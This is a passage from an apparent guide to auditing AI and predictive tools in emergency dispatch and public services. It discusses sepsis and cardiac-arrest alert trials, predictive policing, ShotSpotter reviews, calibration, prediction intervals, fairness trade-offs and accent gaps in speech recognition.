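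These figures count only arrests, and most calls are about something else. At the rate in the English study, a service would have to handle about 64,000 dispatches to see 300 arrests. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases of the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. That number is enough for a reasonable estimate of overall accuracy but far too small to rule out a rare failure. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate the number of cases a particular study needs.

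Breaking the results down by group leaves even fewer arrests to test on. If a tenth of the 184 English arrests had involved callers who spoke little English, that group would have had about 18 arrests. Even if the system had caught all 18, its true miss rate for the group could still be 15%. Centres can pool their cases or search old recordings for more arrests. Extra arrests improve the estimate of sensitivity, but the auditor has to leave them out when calculating the share of alerts that are correct, because they make arrests look more common than they are.

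Variations on one case are a poor substitute for new cases. The 64 clear emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test were four cases, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. This is a good way to find out whether those details affect the system's answers, but four cases cannot represent the range of emergencies a service will handle.

### Suppliers' figures and local results

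One of the best-documented examples of a supplier's accuracy figure failing a local test comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, whose medical records software is used across the United States, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test by researchers there on almost 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They got an AUC of 0.63 when they excluded warnings that came after a clinician had already stepped in. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed about two thirds of all the patients with sepsis.

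Epic's calculations were correct, but its developers had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A later study of 77,000 patients, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model was most accurate when the researchers included predictions made after doctors no longer needed a warning. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

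Epic released a second version in 2022, and its reported accuracy has held up much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

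Local testing was still necessary despite the good results. Although all four systems had first tuned the model on their own patients, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. If the system with the threshold of 14 had used 37 instead, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The share of flagged encounters that involved sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. The evaluations also took place after the alerts had gone live. Wong and colleagues warn that the alerts may have changed when doctors ordered tests and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

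An auditor also has to decide whether to score each case once or each prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without tuning it first. The AUC was 0.86 when they used the highest relevant score from each hospital stay and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. The gap in AUC was much smaller at the four larger systems. The same choice arises with software that updates its estimate throughout an emergency call. Counting each call once shows how many emergencies the software catches, while counting each alert gives a better idea of how many false alerts the dispatcher has to deal with.

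Police forecasts have had fewer outside checks. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica (formerly PredPol) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) used fairly generous rules. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the right type happened in the right place at any time during a police shift of more than 11 hours. The reporters drew the prediction boxes slightly larger than Geolitica had. They also left out boxes that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime, but including those boxes made no significant difference.

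But the success rate makes the software look worse than it was. Geolitica made about 80 predictions a day, and Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. Even if each of those crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only about 1.4%. The share of crimes the software anticipated is a more useful measure, and it was 10% (34 of 336). To judge that result, an auditor would compare it with that of a simple method, such as picking the blocks with the most crime the previous year, using the same number of predictions. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that many officers there thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

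All these figures depend on reported crime, so they share the weaknesses of the records used to train the software. They do show that the supplier's own evidence was weak. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who praised the software and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol its boxes. A captain in the same department told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used it often, if at all. Geolitica did not respond to questions. SoundThinking, which took on Geolitica's engineers and customers, said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

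### Calibration and prediction intervals

A threshold such as 9% makes sense only if the model's probabilities match how often cardiac arrests actually occur. To check this match, called calibration, an auditor might take 2,000 calls to which the model gave about a 10% chance of arrest. About 200 of them should be arrests. If only 60 are, the model's estimates are about three times too high, and a service using a 9% threshold will send out far more crews than it intended. A model can rank callers well and still fail this check, as most of the language models studied by Yamin and colleagues did. The researchers suggest choosing the threshold using a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed, which works as long as the ranking is sound and conditions stay the same.

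Time estimates need a similar check. Suppose one ambulance should arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and another in 11 minutes, give or take 1. If the patient needs help within 12 minutes, the second is safer, but software that shows only the single estimates will make the first look better. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) added such ranges, called prediction intervals, to travel-time estimates for the Skåne region of southern Sweden.

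They had records of 22,360 ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021. After removing trips between places with identical coordinates, and trips with an average speed below 5 or above 150 km/h, they had 20,738 left. Their best model was a small neural network that used the origin, destination, distance, priority, day, hour and a stored Google estimate. It was wrong by 4.4 minutes on average. Their simplest method then turned each estimate into an interval:

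1. Train the model on 70% of the trips.
2. Use it to predict another 15% of the trips, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Find the margin of error that covers about 90% of those trips, which was 8.8 minutes.
4. Add and subtract that margin for every new prediction, so that an estimate of 20 minutes becomes 11.2 to 28.8 minutes.

On the last 15% of the trips, which were not used in the earlier steps, 89.1% of the actual times fell inside the interval. This share, called the coverage, was very close to the 90% target. But a fixed margin is too wide for short trips and too narrow for long ones, and coverage fell to about 83% among the longest quarter of trips. A second method estimated a separate range for each trip and then adjusted it. Its intervals were two or three minutes wider on average, and its coverage stayed between 88.9% and 91.6% at all distances. Across the three priority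 levels, coverage was between about 86% and 92% for every method.

An overall accuracy figure can be badly misleading for rare routes. To illustrate this, Abid and colleagues also tried a crude interval that was the same for every trip in the region. It covered 96.5% of trips overall, but only 44.2% of trips on routes that appeared five times or fewer in the data.

The method's mathematical guarantee of coverage holds only if new trips resemble the old ones. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in each of twenty random splits of the data, but every split mixed trips from the same two years, so this doesn't test how a new hospital or a closed bridge would affect the results. The researchers also used a speed filter to remove implausibly slow trips, which a dispatcher couldn't identify in advance. Of the remaining trips, only 2,345 were emergencies and 14,421 were routine. Before relying on the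 intervals, a service would want to see the coverage for emergency trips in a later year, without the speed filter.

### When the same caller could get a different answer

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about a particular person. Suppose each catches 850 of the same 1,000 cardiac arrests. If they miss the same 150 people, it makes no difference which one the service buys. If they miss entirely different people, the choice of model determines whether 300 callers have their arrest caught or missed.

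This happens because many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. Training often starts from random settings, and a different start can produce a different model. The versions tend to agree on typical callers, for whom the data are clear, and disagree on unusual ones. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. An auditor can ask the provider to train the model several times, changing only the random start, and count the calls on which the versions disagree.

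*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes sending such unstable cases to a person. The method combines several models and checks whether their answer is clear-cut and stays the same when the input changes slightly. It let far fewer wrong predictions through than checking a single model did, and sent moderately more cases to people. The tests used standard language and data-table tasks, where a reviewer has time to think, but a person handling an emergency call would have to decide in seconds. The models may also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is accurate.

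A single product that uses a language model may give different answers to the same input, because such software usually picks its words partly at random. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran four versions of a telephone triage system ten times each on the same 50 written cases. The answer changed at least once in 20% of the cases when a language model used only its general knowledge, and in 6% when it had to work through a nurse's guideline question by question, as in the product they were developing. Without the guideline, the model was also wrong on all ten runs in 12 of the 50 cases, and repeating the runs would not have corrected those errors.

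Other researchers have found very little variation between runs. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), the systems caught between 86.1% and 87.0% of emergencies in each of three runs. That rate can stay the same even if the systems miss different emergencies each time, so an auditor should count the calls whose answer changes. Three runs are also too few to test dangerous calls. If a model gets a particular call wrong one time in 20, there is an 86% chance that it will get the call right in all three runs, and it takes about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

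A developer's instructions to a language model can affect its results more than chance does. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), repeating the same test hardly changed the results. Overall accuracy was 53.2% when the instructions defined four levels of urgency and asked the chatbots to choose one, and 58.9% when the instructions asked only for a sentence of advice. Nearly all the errors in the second case were overtriage. A locked version of a system therefore has to include the instructions.

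Rewording the calls tests whether the model responds to the emergency or to the way somebody describes it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used a language model to rewrite patients' messages, making the writer sound less certain or more colourful, or changing or removing the patient's gender. The medical facts were supposed to stay the same, so the advice should have too. It helps to test people on the same reworded cases, since the rewording may affect them as well. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), clinicians averaged 83.5% accuracy on cases with gender removed, while five language models ranged from 55.4% to 82.8%.

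For emergency calls, the best rewordings come from what callers actually say. In the English study, callers said the patient was not breathing in only 58% of cardiac arrests, and said the patient was breathing in 30%. Written test cases tend to be tidier. Janiszewski and colleagues reported 95% accuracy on 566 cases written to match the guidelines their system uses, but only 41% and 58% on two sets of cases from other researchers. Clinical experts judged that the other researchers' cases left out details the guidelines needed. The system treats anything the notes do not mention as absent, whereas a call-taker would ask about it.

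## Does it improve decisions and outcomes once people use it?

A model that does well on local calls affects outcomes only when somebody acts on its output, so an audit has to test the software and its users together and compare their results with what the service achieved without it. Very few emergency services have done this, and the existing trials have found smaller benefits than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

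### How an accurate model can fail in use

Staff may ignore the AI system. If four in five of its alerts are false alarms, a dispatcher who disregards them all will be right most of the time, but will also disregard the alerts that are correct.

The opposite failure is over-reliance, often called automation bias, in which people accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. They can also be misled when no alert appears. A dispatcher who is used to seeing an alert for every cardiac arrest may take the lack of one to mean that the patient's heart is beating, and stop asking about breathing.

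Prompts also take time to read. A prompt that adds ten seconds to each of 100,000 calls a year uses about 278 hours of call-taking time while other callers wait. False alarms tie up crews as well, and a study that follows only cardiac arrests leaves out the stroke patient whose ambulance was across town at a false alarm.

### The steps of evidence

A service can look for these problems in four steps. The software has no influence on real cases in the first two, and some in the last two:

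| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer plays out invented calls under a new plan | Which plans look promising and which to drop | How staff will react, or the effect of anything left out |
| Shadow mode | The model runs on live cases and nobody sees its output | Accuracy on live data | Whether staff would act on the output, or whether acting would help |
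| Limited pilot | Some staff use it for a short time | Faults, delays, workload and how often staff follow it | Whether the software caused a change in outcomes |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which calls, shifts or districts get it | Its effect on decisions and outcomes, given enough cases | Rare harms, or its effect in a different service |

Allocation models depend most on simulation, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the ambulances had been stationed elsewhere. A predictive model can be tested in shadow mode without being simulated first, if live data are available.

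### Simulating an ambulance service

In April 2026, De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, described a simulation of the service around Rieti, a small city in the mountains of central Italy. Thirteen ambulances at 12 bases cover about 150,000 people. The simulation works as follows:

1. It generates calls at random, following the pattern of times and places in the service's 2023 records.
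2. It assigns an available ambulance according to the distance to the patient. The time for questioning the caller, preparing the crew and treating the patient comes from the same records.
3. It takes the travel time from a route planner and corrects it using real trips. On weekdays outside rush hour, for example, urgent trips to a patient took about 13% less time than the planner estimated.
4. If the patient needs a hospital, it picks a suitable one, adds any wait to hand the patient over, and then frees the ambulance.

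The researchers ran a simulated year 30 times and compared the averages with what happened in 2023:

| | 2023 records | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls | 10,399 | 10,391 |
| Urgent calls reached within 10 minutes | 17.0% | 21.9% |
| Urgent calls reached within 20 minutes | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Urgent calls reached within 30 minutes | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Share of calls handled by the Rieti base | 42.9% | 39.9% |

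De Santis and colleagues consider this close enough to guide decisions, and it is within the margins other researchers in the field accept. But the simulation overestimates the share of calls reached quickly. At 20 minutes, the threshold they use to compare plans, it is off by five percentage points, or about 530 urgent calls a year. If it predicted a gain of two points from moving an ambulance, a manager would have to assume that the error was about the same with and without the move and so cancelled out.

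The check was also fairly easy to pass, because the simulation's inputs and the results it was checked against both came from the 2023 records. The match on the number of calls is weak evidence of accuracy, since the simulation generates calls at the 2023 rate. A more convincing test would be to predict results for a year that the modellers had not used, or the effect of a base that the service had since opened or closed.

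An auditor should also read a simulation's assumptions. In the Rieti simulation, an ambulance on its way to a minor call cannot switch to an urgent one, and an ambulance returning to base cannot take a new call. The researchers say most of their assumptions match the rules of many regional services, and they included several delays that others leave out. They cite a review in which 66% of studies set the time for questioning the caller to zero or did not mention it, and 78% ignored the time a crew needs to get ready. Leaving out these delays makes repositioning plans look better than they are. The review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* reports that studies of repositioning idle ambulances often find a 10–20% cut in mean response time. Before relying on such a figure, a service should check whether it came from a simulation and which delays the simulation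 included.

### A year in shadow mode

One of the clearest examples of shadow mode comes from housing, where scarce help must also be shared out. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives rental assistance to tenants facing eviction, roughly in the order in which they apply. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues built a model to find the tenants most likely to become homeless (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024). In September 2022 it produced a list of 100 people, about as many as the county can help in a month. The county kept distributing assistance as before while the researchers waited to see what happened.

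By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 people on the list had used homelessness services. This precision (positive predictive value) of 22% was close to the model's average of 20% on old data, but with a single list of 100 people, the model's true precision could be anywhere from about 14% to 31%. Only about 2% of all tenants facing eviction become homeless within a year. A simpler method, which ranked tenants by how recently they had last been homeless, averaged 15% on the old data, so most of the improvement over chance did not require machine learning.

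The live run was valuable because its predictions could not draw on information recorded later, a problem known as leakage that had already affected the project. In an early version, a missing age strongly predicted whether a person would become homeless. County programmes filled in people's ages when they came for help, so the "old" records reflected what happened later.

During the year, only 12 of the 100 people received rental assistance. Another 17 never applied, received no help and became homeless.

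It did not show how many of those 17 people the money would have kept in their homes. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* reports that, as the county began piloting the model, officials found that the people at highest risk often need other help besides money, such as mental health care, while families with children can often stay housed with financial help alone. Ranking people by risk is therefore different from ranking them by how much they would benefit from the help. The county also says many of the people it assisted in the pilot are still housed. That would probably be true without the assistance, since 78 of the 100 people on the shadow list did not use homelessness services during the year and few of them had received any assistance.

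Vajiac and colleagues therefore planned a randomised trial. The county would draw up one list with the model and another by its usual method, then choose at random who on each list received money. Because this would deny money to people who would otherwise have received it, they also considered comparing applicants who happened to call when funds were available with those who called when the money had run out. An earlier study in Chicago did this and found that the first group was 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months.

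Similarly, an ambulance service that tests an AI system in shadow mode can confirm that a flagged patient was in cardiac arrest, but it won't know whether the dispatcher would have believed the alert or whether the patient would have lived.

### What a pilot adds

In a pilot, a few staff use the software for a limited time. This is a good way to find practical faults, such as a prompt that covers the address field or a server that cannot handle the load on a Saturday night. However, a pilot does not measure benefit well if the only comparison is with the period before the pilot.

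*Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* (2026) compared 587 emergency cases in Anyang, China, from before a new AI-enabled system was introduced with 621 from afterwards. The median response time fell from 9.8 to 6.7 minutes. The share of cardiac arrest patients whose circulation returned rose from 18% (20 of 112) to 31% (39 of 126). The AI may have contributed to these large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes between the two periods, such as changes in staffing, traffic or training, or the attention that comes with a new project.

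A service can cheaply get better evidence of the software's effects by choosing at random which shifts or desks get it first. Seattle did not do this, and more than two years after the prompts went live, it still had no outcome measures to share.

### The Copenhagen alerts

Researchers in Copenhagen tested a cardiac arrest model first on old recordings and then in a randomised trial. Corti, which supplies Seattle's software, made the model. Seattle's medical director, Michael Sayre, co-authored both studies.

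Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran a machine learning model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 were about cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.4% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It found 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed and missed 10 that they had recognised. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But it raised more false alarms, and 21% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

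The test on recordings had already given reasons to expect less from live use. The researchers scored the model on its output at the end of each recording, when it would be too late to help the caller. They trained and tested it on separate recordings, but all the calls came from the same centre and the same year. The model also missed more than half of the 253 cardiac arrests that dispatchers had missed.

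The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a call as a likely cardiac arrest, chance decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who saw one could ignore it, but if they followed it they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. Afterwards, the researchers used the national cardiac arrest registry to identify the real arrests:

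| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for CPR | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.15 for recognition, the main outcome). The model itself worked about as well as before. Across all the calls it processed, it recognized 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

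Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. Only calls that the model had flagged could enter the trial, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these when the alert was hidden. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, so the trial does not prove that the alerts were useless.

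Dispatchers often did not act on the alerts, and they missed 22 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. The most obvious explanation is that only 17.8% of alerts were right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell a correct alert from a false one. The researchers said in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The servers were also too small and processed only 75% of calls, which probably made the system harder to trust. The alerts also came late. Dispatchers who saw one recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see one.

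The researchers calculated that if dispatchers in the two groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to people who did not need them, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Obeying every alert would be worthwhile only if the service considered a missed arrest at least 28 times as bad as a needless response.

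The trial's main result could not have reflected any harm from false alarms. The researchers excluded 4,283 false alarms after randomisation because they were counting recognised arrests, so a dispatcher who treated every alert as an arrest would have scored 100%. Hiding alerts from the comparison group may also have skewed the result. If dispatchers had come to rely on the software, seeing no alert could have made them less suspicious than if they had never had it, so the trial would overstate the benefit. If they had instead learned from earlier alerts what to listen for, as the researchers suggest, they would have done better even without alerts, and the trial would understate the benefit.

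### The Swedish risk scores

A second trial found a fragile benefit. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland where two or more patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. Dispatch nurses had already given all of these patients a low priority, but some turn out to be sicker than others.

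When this happened, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score. The score combined four predictions, including whether the crew would find something abnormal in its first examination and whether the patient would need an urgent trip to hospital. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and made the decision.

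The researchers judged the result by each patient's National Early Warning Score, which summarises vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, measured when a crew arrived. The software had not been trained to predict this score, so the test did not just measure how well it predicted its own training target. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it, a gain of one more correct choice in about every 17 decisions. Picking at random would have achieved 55.7%, partly because ties counted as correct.

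The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that this means little. They filled in some missing vital signs using a method that involves random numbers, and a different set could make the result non-significant. They had planned to include 1,500 cases but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. The groups were also uneven (660 and 585 cases), possibly because dispatchers pressed the button again when the software showed them nothing. The researchers had written code to keep repeated cases in the same group, but it did not catch every attempt.

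Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software chose 80.9% of the time. When they could not see its choice, they picked the same patient 54.0% of the time, so the software clearly changed their decisions. One likely reason they followed it, when the Copenhagen dispatchers often did not follow theirs, is that they had asked for the advice at a moment when they had to choose a patient. Following it also required no extra ambulances, since one ambulance would go to one patient either way. A cardiac arrest alert, by contrast, interrupts a conversation and commits two vehicles.

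The software marked each recommendation as high or low confidence, but the dispatchers followed both kinds almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Its recommendations were right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases. The researchers estimate that the dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the software.

The software also seems to have saved time. The median wait between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The trial does not show whether any patient was better off. It excluded urgent calls for safety reasons, so it provides no evidence about them.

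In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only these two randomised trials. In most of the 18 studies they included, researchers developed a model and tested it on old data. Lee, Kim and Chang had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the risk of bias in the Swedish trial as high.

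### Predictive policing experiments

Police trials usually randomise whole districts, because a patrol affects everyone nearby. In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, gave commanders in three districts a model's forecasts of where property crime was likely, while three other districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood, found no statistically significant difference in property crime over seven months. It gave several possible explanations: six districts may have been too few to reveal a modest effect, commanders did not carry out the planned response consistently, and the forecasts may have been no more useful than the maps. An auditor assessing such a result should first check whether officers did what the experiment required.

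*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues, tested different ways of using the same crime forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to send a marked car to the predicted areas, send an unmarked car, only tell officers where the areas were, or work as usual. With marked cars, property crime in the predicted areas was about 31% lower than expected, but these small areas had too few crimes for the result to be statistically significant. The other two approaches made no meaningful difference, and none of the three clearly reduced violent crime. So the response mattered at least as much as the forecast, and even the effect of marked cars was probably too small to affect crime across a district. Because every district had forecasts from the same software, the experiment could not show whether an ordinary crime map would have worked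 as well.

### The ShotSpotter reviews

ShotSpotter uses street microphones to detect sounds that may be gunfire. Software classifies each sound, a company employee reviews it, and the police receive an alert with a location. The maker, now called SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers.

In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of the 50,176 gunshot-detection alerts it examined from January 2020 to May 2021. The review also found that some officers treated a history of frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there, which a test of the microphones' accuracy would not have revealed.

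A June 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the eight months sampled. In June 2023 alone, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts they could not confirm, time they could have spent on other calls.

The company replied that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, because people who fire guns usually leave and officers may not find a shell casing in the dark. It says the system is 97% accurate, but that figure is based largely on errors reported by police departments, so it counts an alert as correct unless someone reports a problem. Readers of the reviews, on the other hand, may count every unconfirmed alert as false. An auditor could reduce this uncertainty by firing guns at known times and places, and by sending a team to search thoroughly after a random sample of alerts.

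Even then, nobody would know whether the alerts help. The strongest argument for the system is that police can reach a wounded person when no one has called 911. To test that argument, a city would have to compare what happens to shooting victims with and without the alerts, ideally by turning the alerts on one district at a time, in random order.

### Outcomes an audit should demand

Survival is the outcome people care about most, but one city rarely has enough cases to measure a change in it. Suppose software raised survival after cardiac arrest from 10% to 12%. A trial would need about 7,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and Copenhagen has about 1,200 arrests a year. Services can pool their cases in a joint trial. Otherwise, they will have to rely mainly on measures closer to the decision, with evidence that these are linked to survival. An audit should ask for:

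- Deaths, serious harm and, after a cardiac arrest, brain damage, even if the numbers are too small to settle anything alone.
- Undertriage and overtriage together, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other.
- The time from answering the call to recognising the problem, sending a crew and reaching the patient.
- Response times for callers whose cases the software played no part in, and the number of hours when no ambulance was free.
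- How often staff followed the software when it was right and when it was wrong, and how many emergencies they caught when it raised no alert.
- The share of calls that the software failed to process, and how staff performed on those calls.
- The comparison group, the main outcome and the number of cases, all fixed in writing before the first live call, with an explanation if the trial stopped early.

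## Who bears its errors?

A dispatch system can save lives across a city and still harm callers with certain accents or people who live far from the nearest station. City-wide figures hide this harm, so an auditor has to break them down, comparing error rates between groups of callers for a predictive model and waiting times between areas for an allocation model.

### Error rates by group

The auditor should calculate three of the accuracy measures separately for each language, accent, area, age band, sex, ethnic group and type of disability that the data allow:

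- The miss rate, which is 100% minus the sensitivity. A group with a higher miss rate waits longer for help it needs.
- The false alarm rate, which is 100% minus the specificity. On police calls, a false alarm can bring armed officers to somebody who has done nothing wrong.
- Calibration, checked against the outcome that matters and not a stand-in such as the costs in Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

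Error rates are hard to compare between groups when one group is small. An auditor needs about 250 cardiac arrests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model misses 25% of arrests in one and 15% in the other. If arrests were as common as in the English study of emergency calls, each group would have to account for more than 50,000 dispatches. Few services will have that many for a minority language, so most will need pooled data or staged tests.

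### Why the measures conflict

Measures of fairness can conflict, so more data would not settle everything. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. DRJ's *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements* reports that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to falsely flag Black defendants as high risk as it was to falsely flag White defendants. The software's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims can be true.

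Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group's calls that are real emergencies, and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Two groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same miss rate, false alarm rate and PPV, unless the model raises no false alarms or misses every true case. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score that is calibrated in both groups must have different averages for the two groups' true cases, their other cases, or both.

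In the earlier cardiac arrest example, the PPV fell from 22% to 12% when arrests were half as common. Suppose the two figures come from an older and a younger district of one city. To raise the younger district's PPV to 22% with the same miss rate, the service would have to halve the false alarm rate there, from 3% to 1.5%. Keeping the false alarm rate at 3% would make 22% impossible, because the model would have to catch 171% of the arrests.

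A public body has to decide which measure matters most. For ambulance calls, there is a good case for equal miss rates across groups, because the person whose emergency the model misses may die, while the burden of a false alarm is spread over everyone else. The service could equalize the rates by lowering the alert threshold for the group with the higher miss rate, but then two callers with the same estimated risk would get different treatment. False alarms deserve more weight for police calls than for ambulance calls.

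The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure, but they do not justify a large gap. Part of a gap may come from poor information about one group, such as a bad transcript, which a service can fix without making other groups worse off. The base rates may also be wrong if they come from biased records.

### Accents, noise and silence

Bad transcripts are common enough to justify testing transcription separately. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken.

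In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. Typical gaps would be smaller, since each comparison used the accent with the worst results.

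The gap shrank reliably with newer systems in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it grew again over the latest releases. On another set, the word error rate for people with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a Meta system than with the OpenAI system released just before it. A supplier that swaps one recogniser for another could therefore make the product far worse for some callers and barely change it for others. The developers' own tests would often miss this, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports took any account of accents.

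Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine. The most accurate system got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers, a ratio of three to one. The least accurate system had the smallest ratio between its highest and lowest group error rates, about 1.6, but it got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers. A buyer who chose by the ratio alone would pick the system that was worst for everybody, so Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the ratio and the error rate for each group.

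The researchers also degraded the recordings. Cutting out 30% of the sound narrowed the gaps between ethnic groups, again because everyone's transcript became bad. Adding silence, which also occurs when callers are hiding, hurt or struggling to breathe, widened the gaps in some systems. Inserting silence equal to a quarter of a recording's length raised the ratio between the worst-served and best-served accents from about 3 to 15 in a small version of OpenAI's Whisper. A larger version tended to add words that nobody had said when it transcribed Indian accents, and turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens".

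None of these recordings were emergency calls, which are probably harder to transcribe. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls in Caribbean accents, warns that people under stress tend to fall back into deeper dialect. It cites a system whose word error rate on Jamaican Patois was still 30% after extra training, compared with under 5% for standard English. Analysing tone of voice doesn't easily solve the problem. In another study it cites, software that recognised emotions with 63% accuracy in the laboratory was only 45.6% accurate on real emergency calls. This is a concern for Seattle, where the fire chief says the nurse-line prompts depend partly on the caller's pace and tone.

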